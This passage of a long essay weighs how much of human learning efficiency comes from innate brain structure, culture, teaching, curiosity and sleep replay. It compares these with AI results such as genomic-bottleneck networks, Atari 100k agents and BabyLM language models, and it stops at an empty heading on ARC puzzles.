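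Experiments on the visual cortex don't settle whether its connections carry useful content before an animal has any experience. Animals whose eyelids researchers have kept closed from birth still develop cells that respond to lines at particular angles. However, before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity pass across the retina, and when researchers disrupt these waves, the cells develop abnormally. The cortex may therefore be learning from genetically specified practice signals. If so, the genome would need to describe only the waves to pass on knowledge about vision.

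*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises an interview in which Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues against innate structure. According to *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he accepts that evolution may explain why people see and walk so well, but not why they quickly learn mathematics, programming or driving, which their ancestors never did. He concludes that "people might have just better machine learning, period." This is good evidence against a separate instinct for each skill, but general innate abilities, such as a sense of space or quantity, could still help with all of them. An adult who learns to program also draws on years of earlier learning.

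### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested how much ability a small "genome" can carry. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller one, the genome, to generate its weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates how strongly they should connect. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used the small network's output as the large network's new starting point.

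| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

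Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to 10%, so the small network had captured the pattern of connections as well as the right range of values. On the video game BeamRider, performance stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, they reported excellent performance at 4.9-fold compression and a modest decline beyond that.

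The compressed networks started ahead but didn't learn any faster. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same score. If brains worked like this, innate structure would explain why a colt can walk within hours of birth but not why a student learns algebra from a few examples.

The results on new tasks were better, though mixed. A network compressed on digits was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. In a test that transferred only the first layer from photographs to house numbers, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data with a compressed layer, compared with 4.8 with a directly copied one. The compressed cheetah also adapted faster when gravity increased by half. Ordinary training had often taught the cheetah to slide on its back or tumble on its head, and it had to unlearn these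 movements. Compression seems to have favoured simpler solutions that still worked when conditions changed.

Later work supports this. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that generates a range of likely values for each weight and performs better at high compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks with feedback connections performed equally well on two tasks when a small network generated their weights, and that those weights were much more compressible.

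The brain would need far more compression than any of these networks achieved. A researcher quoted in Diamond's *DNA to AI* gives a figure of 400,000-fold. Larger networks may be easier to compress by this method, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. But the experiments don't show how hard it is to find the right genome, because they relied on repeatedly copying what the large network had learned back into its genome, which natural selection can't do.

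### The short step from chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated six or seven million years ago, in about the last 1% of the history of nervous systems. Their genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which would fit in nine megabytes, and most of those differences probably have no effect.

Byrnes thinks the core of intelligence is simple, partly because evolution had little time to add anything complicated. Zador uses the same fact to argue that the hard part came earlier. He sees no evidence that the human brain works on any principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and concludes that language and reason may be fairly easy to achieve once the older foundation is in place. That foundation took vertebrates hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so he advises AI researchers to aim for the intelligence of a mouse first.

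Both arguments are consistent with the human brain being mostly a chimpanzee brain scaled up about three times. Other researchers attribute much of the gap between human and chimpanzee abilities to culture, which would leave even less for genetic changes to explain. The short evolutionary distance between the two species limits only how much evolution the last step to humans required. It doesn't show whether earlier evolution produced mainly a general learning algorithm or mainly a large stock of innate structure.

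Engineers have not followed the order Zador recommended. LLMs learned to write and reason without first acquiring a mouse's abilities to move about and survive. But people who already had those abilities wrote the text that LLMs learned from, so LLMs' success doesn't show that a machine without them could learn from as few words as a child does.

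## How much of human ability comes from culture and upbringing?

To become an engineer, a person needs a language, numbers, algebra, a way of testing ideas and a large stock of known results, and gets almost all of these from other people over about twenty years. Some of what the argument from brain efficiency attributes to the brain's learning algorithm may therefore be work that other people did. But LLMs also learn from what people have worked out, so both brains and LLMs benefit from culture.

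### Explorers who starved where other people thrived

Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge that builds up over generations until it exceeds what anyone could invent in a lifetime. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that this process let people settle almost every habitat on land, and that individual intelligence would not have been enough. Some of their evidence comes from European explorers who got stranded in places where local people lived well.

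*The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2016) describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper's Creek in Australia in 1861 and couldn't live by hunting or fishing. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers later tried to make their own. Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha made it safer by roasting the spores, grinding the flour with water and exposing the cakes to ash. Burke and Wills didn't know this process, and they grew weaker and died despite eating until they were full. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

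Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 with a large library and enough food for three years. In 1846 ice trapped its two ships off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone eventually died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

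Franklin's men had about two years to work out how to live off the island, but the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland had much longer to solve a similar problem. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. Boyd and colleagues report that the survivors remembered these tools but could not recreate them. They lived without them for about forty years, until migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back.

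The brain's learning algorithm was working in all these people, but it did not make up for the knowledge they lacked. Amundsen's success shows how quickly a person with the same algorithm can learn a solution that someone else already has.

People can also improve a technique without understanding it. The BBC describes an experiment in which participants placed weights on a wheel's spokes to make it roll downhill faster, and each person's best design went to the next person. Later participants did much better but showed no sign of knowing why. Some of what looks like individual ability therefore comes from many people's trial and error.

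### Children compared with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether young children are generally cleverer than apes or mainly better at learning from others. They gave the same sixteen tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved copying, communicating and working out what someone else could see or wanted to do.

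| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have special skills for learning from other people, and that they use these skills to acquire most other distinctively human abilities. They acknowledged that children may instead have a general talent for working out hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, since children also did better on several tasks about causes.

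The comparison between apes and children was uneven. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object that the apes were in cages and that the children had spent their lives among people who point at things. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the only two apes raised in human surroundings followed pointing about as well as children did. Two apes are a very small sample, but the result suggests that upbringing matters for apes too.

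The equal scores on physical tasks are also weaker evidence than they seem. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons scored much like apes, so the tasks may be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the toddlers matched them in a quarter of the time. The experiment supports the claim that children are unusually good at learning from people, but it gives much less reason to think they are ordinary at learning everything else.

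### Learning how to think

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, believes that people learn some of their ways of thinking from each other, as well as the things they think about. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) starts with the example of reading. Writing is at most about 6,000 years old, too recent for genes for reading to have evolved. Yet literate adults have specialised brain mechanisms for reading, which developed as they were taught to read.

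She thinks the same is true of imitation, language and understanding other people's minds. In her view, genes make a modest contribution, giving humans a friendlier temperament than other apes, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and stronger general abilities to learn and to control impulses. Her evidence includes a large study of newborns that found no imitation of any of the eleven gestures it tested, and the finding that identical twins at age five are no more alike in their understanding of minds than fraternal twins.

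Some evidence conflicts with Heyes's theory. *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?* (2023) reports that people's brain activity while performing a sequence differed depending on whether they had learned it by watching a hand or from text. Heyes's theory predicts no such difference, because on her account both kinds of learning rely on the same basic mechanisms. The difference could have several causes, as the paper acknowledges.

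If Heyes is even partly right, a perfect copy of a newborn's learning algorithm would learn less efficiently than an adult until someone taught it how to learn.

### A language without teachers

Deaf children in Nicaragua provide the best evidence that people can create some of what they usually learn from their culture. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another, and no shared sign language emerged. They used home signs, which are gesture systems that a deaf person develops with hearing relatives.

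This changed when a special school in Managua expanded in the late 1970s and a vocational school followed. Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, put the number of deaf students at more than 400 by 1983, though *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* (2024) gives 251. The teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. None of the children knew a deaf adult who signed. But they could gesture to each other on the buses and in the school grounds, and they began to build a language.

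Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, compared three cohorts of ten signers, all of whom had started by the age of six. Each signer watched a cartoon and retold it. The researchers looked at how the signers described movements such as rolling down a hill, which combine a manner (rolling) with a path (down). They also recorded the gestures ten hearing Nicaraguans made while telling the story in Spanish.

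| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path as separate signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who joined from 1984 to 1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some descriptions used both methods, so a row's percentages can add up to more than 100%. Separate signs matter because people can recombine them, as speakers do with words. Signers in all three cohorts also invented a pattern that the hearing speakers never used to show that two things happened at once. They repeated one sign before and after the other, as in "roll, descend, roll".

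Senghas and Coppola found a similar pattern in another part of the grammar. To show that the same man was seen and then paid, a signer can direct the signs for "see" and "pay" towards the same place. People who joined after 1983 used this device more than those who had joined earlier, but only if they joined by the age of ten. So young children had added to the language they received.

The children had no grammar to copy, and within about fifteen years they had created one. That is hard to explain if people only absorb what others already know. The case isn't unique, since *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (2025) describes Cena, another new sign language, which arose in a village.

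However, no child did this alone, and home signers who never joined a signing community did not develop a full language. Senghas and colleagues also suspect that evolution has adapted children's learning to language. If so, the Nicaraguan case is weak evidence about whether a group could invent calculus as easily.

Heyes uses the same community as evidence for her own view. The earliest signers had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. When researchers tested whether signers understood that someone else could believe something false, the earliest signers did worse than those who had joined later, despite being ten years older. They had created a grammar, but their extra years of watching people had not made up for the lack of conversation about what people think.

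### The dispute between Byrnes and a critic

Byrnes brought up Nicaragua in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He had written that if neuroscientists had a correct and complete theory of the cortex, their simulations could do everything people do, including inventing new sciences. A critic replied that even the correct algorithm would do little without five to fifteen years of training and other people to imitate. The critic knew of brilliant people with hardly any schooling, but none who had grown up without human company.

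Byrnes answered that no upbringing would make the existing simulations capable, whereas people collectively invented the language, science and technology they now teach. He also said that clever, motivated people will teach themselves mathematics or engineering if someone gives them a library. The critic thought language had probably taken centuries or millennia to develop, and that a fair test of an algorithm would have to allow for that time. Byrnes disagreed, citing the Nicaraguan children, but he changed his essay to say that a correct theory "could be turned into" a capable simulation.

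The critic is right about individuals and Byrnes is right about humanity as a whole. But humanity used a great many brains. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10²⁴ FLOP each:

10¹¹ people × 10²⁴ FLOP = 10³⁵ FLOP

That is a billion training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Invention required far less, since most people spent most of their lives on other things and much of the thinking was duplicated. Even so, a company could not expect one brain-like learner to reinvent civilisation with the compute a brain uses in one lifetime.

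### What a new algorithm could inherit

A new algorithm would not have to rediscover human knowledge, because people have written much of it down. AI companies already have trillions of words of text that the algorithm could learn from. Humans' reliance on culture therefore makes a sudden advance of the kind premise 6 describes only a little less likely.

Culture also can't easily explain why a child needs so many fewer words than an LLM. The LLM receives more of humanity's accumulated knowledge than any child does, although the child receives it in a better way. Parents talk about what the child is looking at, and Heyes cites studies in which adults often correct children's grammar. *The cultural evolution of teaching* lists spotting a learner's errors and tracking their progress among the skills a teacher needs. A textbook has exercises in a sensible order, but it has no way to detect that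 a particular reader has misunderstood fractions.

Text also leaves out much practical skill. The Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was, and a written description might not have helped them much more than their memories did.

People often need less formal teaching than one might assume, though. According to Boyd and colleagues, adults in many societies discourage children's questions and rarely explain what they are doing. Children become competent hunters by watching, copying and practising with toy tools, although people usually need lessons to become engineers.

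### Hours of teaching

The figures below are rough assumptions about an engineer's upbringing in a rich country.

| Part of the upbringing | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Carers' direct attention before school | 5 years at 2 hours a day | 3,650 |
| School lessons | 13 years at 1,000 hours | 13,000 |
| University classes | 4 years at 500 hours | 2,000 |
| Homework and private study | 13 years at 200 hours, then 4 at 1,000 | 6,600 |
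| Total | | About 25,000 |

This is about a fifth of a person's waking hours over twenty-two years. Little of it is individual attention. In a class of twenty-five, each pupil's share of the teacher's time over thirteen years is 520 hours.

Most of this could run much faster in software. Someone who spoke at 150 words a minute for all 25,000 hours would say 225 million words, or about 290 million tokens. An LLM tutor writing 100 tokens a second could produce that many in 34 days, about thirty times as fast as speech. A learner that needed as much compute as the brain, at the central estimate, would need about 75 H100s to keep up. The tutor could also mark work immediately, and in programming and much of mathematics a computer can check the answers.

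Practice with physical equipment or with people is harder to speed up. If a tenth of the hours, or 2,500, had to happen in real time, they would take about 104 days without a break. Several robots could share the work, but only if the algorithm could combine what they learned. Byrnes thinks it will be easy to provide the virtual worlds and online material that his system would learn from. Nobody can test this without the algorithm, and he may be underestimating how much a learner needs someone to correct it.

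Even if an AI system needed a slow and expensive upbringing, this would limit the number of AI agents much less than it limits the number of human engineers. Every new engineer has to be taught from the beginning, but a company could train one AI system and copy its weights. Copies meant for different jobs would need separate training only after the training those jobs have in common.

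## Do a body, curiosity and replay explain how people learn from so little?

Children learn partly by picking things up, dropping them, asking questions and looking at whatever interests them, and their brains replay earlier events during sleep. An LLM does none of this while it learns to predict text. If these activities explain why people learn from so little, engineers may be able to copy them without finding a new core algorithm.

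### Choosing what to ask

A learner that chooses its own examples sometimes needs far fewer of them. *Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues) gives the example of finding a threshold between 0 and 1. The learner picks a number and is told whether it lies above or below the threshold. The best strategy is to pick 0.5, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. After n answers, the error is at most 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁺¹. If the numbers are picked at random, the error is roughly 1 ÷ n.

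| Answers | Largest error with chosen numbers | Typical error with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.0000005 | 0.05 |

A learner would need about 2,000 random examples to match ten chosen ones.

Castro and colleagues tested whether choosing their own examples helped 33 students learn. Spiky alien eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth ones usually hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the eggs switched from mostly snakes to mostly birds. Students who chose which eggs to hatch did better than those who saw random eggs, as long as few of the outcomes were misleading. When 40% were misleading, choosing gave no visible benefit. A third group watched eggs chosen by a simple algorithm and did better than the students who chose their own, so on this task the algorithm chose better examples than people did.

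The gain is so large here because each answer rules out half the possibilities. Few real subjects allow that, so a learner choosing what to read next can't expect an exponential improvement.

### Acting to find causes

Acting on the world can also separate cause from correlation. Suppose a lamp and a music box always come on together. Someone who only watches could see this a thousand times without learning whether the lamp starts the music, the music starts the lamp, or a hidden timer starts both. Switching on the lamp by hand shows at once whether it starts the music.

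A learner doesn't always have to do the experiment itself, though. LLMs train on many written reports of what people did and what happened as a result, and an LLM working as an agent can run its own experiments in software.

Infants seem to experiment most when something surprises them. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 eleven-month-old infants. Some watched a toy roll down a ramp and stop at a wall, while others saw it appear to pass through the wall. An experimenter then showed them that the toy made a sound. Only the infants who had seen the surprising event learned to connect the sound with the toy.

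In another of their experiments, the infants had a minute to play. Those who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen one hover in mid-air tended to drop it. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a similar result from Sim and Xu, who showed 13-month-olds two boxes of balls in many colours. An experimenter drew balls of only one colour from one of the boxes, and the infants later spent more time reaching into that box.

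*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a simpler explanation for such behaviour. A surprise may just make infants try a wider variety of actions, some of which happen to be informative. That wouldn't explain why Stahl and Feigenson's infants banged objects after one kind of surprise and dropped them after another. But each group had only ten infants, and the dropping result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

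### Rewarding curiosity

Engineers can give a machine something like curiosity. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and its designers can add a bonus for surprise:

reward = task reward + β × (predicted observation − actual observation)²

The number β sets how much the bonus counts. As the program's predictions of one place improve, the bonus there shrinks, so the program gets more reward by going somewhere new.

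In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested a variant of this bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Their program averaged about 8,150 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player, but it needed nearly two billion frames of play, which is more than a year at sixty frames a second. The bonus helped the program find rewards that random play almost never reaches, though it didn't make the program learn as quickly as a person.

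Rewarding a program for surprise can also badly hinder its learning. No program can learn to predict random noise, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let their program change the channel at random. The program then took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

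One remedy is to reward learning progress instead:

bonus = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

If a program's prediction error stays at 0.9 while it watches television static, a bonus for surprise is about 0.9 every time, while a bonus for progress is zero. If its error on a new toy falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the progress bonus is 0.3. Progress is hard to measure because the program may need many attempts to distinguish slow improvement from none.

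### Replay in brains

The hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, is important for remembering places and events. Some of its neurons fire when an animal is in a particular place, so they fire in sequence as a rat runs along a track. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reviews recordings in which the same sequences recur while the animal rests or sleeps. These replays typically last 100 to 300 milliseconds and run about twenty times faster than the original sequence. Some go backwards, in an order the rat may never have experienced. Replays often coincide with brief bursts of fast electrical activity called ripples.

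In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning*, Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026) tested whether this activity helps rats learn. They trained rats to use each of six flavours as a cue to the arm of a maze where food was waiting. Training took thirty days spread over six to eight weeks. Then the researchers replaced three or all six of the flavours. After one session, with three tries at each new flavour, the rats were still mostly guessing. After a rest in a sleep box, they did much better than chance. They needed 1.08 sessions on average to learn new flavours, compared with 16.25 for the original set. When the researchers used electrical pulses to disrupt ripples during the rest, the fast learning did not happen.

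The rats had already spent weeks learning how the maze worked, so replay alone can't explain their speed. Disrupting ripples is also an imperfect test of replay, because Widloski and Foster (2025) found that replay can occur without them (*Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*). Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) disrupted ripples in awake rats and found no effect on memory (*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*).

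In the best-known experiment on people, described in *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition*, Rasch and colleagues had volunteers learn a grid of images while smelling an odour. Those who received the odour again during deep sleep remembered the images better afterwards. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that electrodes inside people's brains have recorded speeded-up replay during sleep, and that stronger and more precise replay predicted better memory the next day. Both findings concern how well people keep a memory, so neither shows that replay lets people learn a general rule from fewer examples.

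### Replay in machines

A program can store its past experiences and train again on random samples of them. It can also learn a world model, which predicts what would happen after each possible action, and then train on the predictions. In a small example from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, a program learning its way through a maze follows each real step with simulated ones.

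| Imagined steps per real step | Runs needed to learn the maze | Total learning, measured in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 × 1 = 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 × 51 = 153 |

The last column treats all runs as equally long, which is only roughly true. With five imagined steps, the learner needed a fifth of the data and little extra computation. Cutting the runs further, from five to three, took five times as much computation. Replay therefore uses extra compute to reduce the data needed, with diminishing returns.

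The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime already includes the hours people spend asleep. Replay may help explain why a child needs so few words, but it is no reason to think a brain-like learner would need less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Learning from a camera on a child's head

If acting were essential, a model that only watched a child's life should learn very little. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video, about 1% of one child's waking life, from a camera the child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained it to give matching internal descriptions to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different ones to frames and words from different moments.

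The network then had to pick which of four frames matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time, close to the 66.7% that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored. But it scored only 34.7% on photographs of single objects against a white background, while CLIP scored 99.4%.

Later studies used data from more children. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, got broadly similar results from three children. About 3.5 times as much data from the original child raised the score only to 63.2%. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours from 48 children. Their best model scored 81.6% on new photographs, but its visual network had already been trained on 1.7 billion internet images. Models that had learned to see only from the children's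 videos did far worse. Connecting words to objects seems to be fairly easy for a learner that can already see well.

Models learned other abilities without words. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the new frame. It learned to judge which of two points was further away, to pick out objects and to predict what happens when a hand pushes something. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that a model can learn to recognise movement and rotation from a child's video, but not from still images.

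| Study | Footage | Test | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues | 61 hours, one child | 22 words, the child's own surroundings | 61.6% | 25% |
| Vong and colleagues | The same | 64 words, new photographs | 34.7% | 25% |
| Vong and Lake | About 500 hours, a separate model for each of three children | 41 words, each child's own surroundings | 51%, 49% and 43% | 25% |
| Frank and colleagues | 2,441 hours, 48 children, plus internet images | 60 words, new photographs | 81.6% | 25% |
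| Aw and colleagues | 868 hours, 34 children | Which point is further away | Over 90% | 50% |

Aw and colleagues also provide some support for premise 3. V-JEPA2, an existing method for learning from video, scored nearly perfectly on their test of pushing and support after its usual training, but not after training on the children's footage. Their own method did well with either kind of data. It did about as well with 132 hours of footage from one child, even when it saw the footage only once, in order of the child's age. A better learning method can therefore learn much more from the same experience, at least for basic vision. However, the researchers wrote the procedures that turn the network's predictions into answers about depth or objects. They suggest that evolution may have supplied something similar in people.

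Although none of these models acted, the children did, and a child who turns to look at a cup puts it in the middle of the frame. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefited from this. The benefit may be small for basic vision, since Aw and colleagues' network learned at least as well from about 670 hours of varied internet video, though people had also chosen where to point those cameras.

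Children also learn words at a different pace from the models. Frank and colleagues estimate that one-year-olds know few of the words in the test, despite having had more hours of experience than the models. Children then improve much faster than the models in their second year. Better memory, attention and understanding of other people could all contribute, but nobody knows which matters most.

### People with limited movement or senses

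A classic animal experiment suggests that movement matters for learning. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to avoid a steep drop. The other may have seen depth without learning to use it to guide its paws.

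Human reasoning depends much less on movement. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and many children who have it never walk. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave reasoning tests to 96 children and teenagers with the disease, who did about as well as healthy ones. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned language through touch with a devoted teacher, and earned a university degree.

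These cases make it unlikely that general intelligence requires walking, sight or hearing. They don't rule out a need for some way to act, because children who can't walk can still choose where to look and what to ask, and Keller explored with her hands.

### Methods and data

Programmers already use methods that choose queries, reward curiosity and replay experience, so the fact that these help people learn isn't evidence of an undiscovered algorithm. The brain may have better versions of them, however. Beyond these methods, a body mostly adds richer data, which cameras and robots can collect once for any number of copies of a model.

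Only better selection of data clearly reduces compute as well. Frank and colleagues found that about 10% of the utterances in their recordings referred to something visible. Training on those alone raised their best model's score from 81.6% to 88.8%, with roughly a tenth of the examples to process. However, they picked the utterances using Gemini, a large commercial model that had itself needed an enormous amount of training. A toddler has to work out which remarks matter without that help, partly by noticing what the speaker is looking at.

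## How close have machines come to human sample efficiency?

Machines now learn some new games from as little experience as people need, but they still need far more words than a child does to learn a language well. Sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) depends heavily on what the learner already knows.

### Atari games after two hours of play

The standard test of learning from a short period of trial and error is Atari 100k. A program gets 100,000 moves in each of 26 video games, or 1.85 hours of play per game according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Researchers put the scores on a scale where random play counts as 0 and a human player as 1:

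score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the human scores for each game. They come from professional players who had practised each game for about two hours.

In 2021 EfficientZero became the first program to beat the human scores on this test. It learned a world model of each game and used it to plan its moves. Its average score over the 26 games was 1.94 and its median was 1.09.

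A high average can be misleading, though. DreamerV3, another program with a world model, averages 1.25 but has a median of only 0.49, according to *NASDAQ* (2026). Two games show how this can happen:

Boxing: (82 − 0.1) ÷ (12.1 − 0.1) ≈ 6.8

Asterix: (1,062 − 210) ÷ (8,503 − 210) ≈ 0.1

Many researchers now prefer the average of the middle half of the results, which ignores the extremes. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) reached 0.96 by that measure in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. They trained five copies of an existing program called BBF side by side and averaged the copies' estimates of how good each move was. A single copy scored 0.84 with an eighth of the compute. One network about as large as the five copies combined scored 0.72 and used fourteen times as much compute as the single copy. All three would probably score higher with more training on each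 move, since BBF's designers got their best results with four times as many updates.

The total compute is modest. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports that its program learned the game Breakout in 17 hours on an RTX 3090, a gaming card that can do about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At the central estimate of brain compute, a person playing for 1.85 hours uses about three times as much:

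program: 61,200 s × 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

person: 6,660 s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An older program, DIAMOND, took 75 hours on the same card, slightly more than the person's total. So on these games, machines are close to people in both experience and compute, even though the programs started from random weights and the players had spent decades seeing and handling things.

However, Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. The set excludes Montezuma's Revenge, on which a program with a curiosity bonus needed nearly two billion frames. Each program also learns a single game and has to start again for the next.

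Some robots have learned simple movements just as quickly. In the DayDreamer experiments of 2022, a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without practising in a simulator first. Its engineers had designed a reward specifically for those movements.

### Language from 100 million words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. Its two main tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that LLMs typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many words as children and still do worse than people on many tests. Nesov guesses that a Claude Opus 4 model was trained on 27 trillion tokens,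 which would imply an even larger gap.

The BabyLM entrants have come close to people on grammar. One test, BLiMP, measures how often a model rates the grammatical sentence in a pair, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", as more probable. Individual people shown the same kind of pairs chose the expected answer about 89% of the time. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, scored about 86% after training on 100 million words. But it scored under 60% on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, where guessing would get 50%. Models seem to need much less text to learn grammar than to learn this kind of knowledge.

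Many teams in the first round tried to imitate how children learn by ordering the text from easy to hard, mostly without success. The winning team trained its model on the same text hundreds of times. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text, partly to reduce the advantage of teams with more compute.

Newer tracks let models learn from images, from several languages, or by interacting with a larger model. This interaction resembles a child's conversations with a parent, but it makes the word count harder to interpret. The larger model may have been trained on trillions of words and can pass on some of what it learned.

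### Better models from the same text

Sample efficiency matters to AI companies because their compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. The simplest response is to train on the same text again, but according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the benefit falls quickly after about four passes. With more passes, a network begins to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

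*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested two remedies on 200 million tokens. The first was a penalty on large weights about thirty times stronger than usual, which let the researchers train larger networks without overfitting. The second was ensembling, which means training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Extrapolating to the point where more compute stops helping, the researchers estimated that the combination would match the standard recipe using 5.17 times less data.

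Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the researchers trained a single network one-eighth its size to imitate it, and that network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Their methods saved even more data when they trained an existing model further on mathematics, which took 17.5 times less data than the ordinary approach.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, improved on earlier recipes with 100 million tokens, about a child's worth. They reduced the model's average prediction error by 0.15 nats, the unit for errors measured with natural logarithms:

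e⁻⁰·¹⁵ ≈ 0.86

That is a 14% fall in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between. They also found that under earlier recipes, a larger compute budget could produce a worse model.

These savings are far too small to close the gap with children. If the 5.17-fold saving held for a frontier model, the model would need 5.2 trillion tokens instead of 27 trillion, which is still 40,000 times what a twelve-year-old has heard. The saving also requires more compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) improved its models by hiding random parts of the text during training, and describes the benefit as "data efficiency rather than compute efficiency".

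### Very small networks on ARC puzzles

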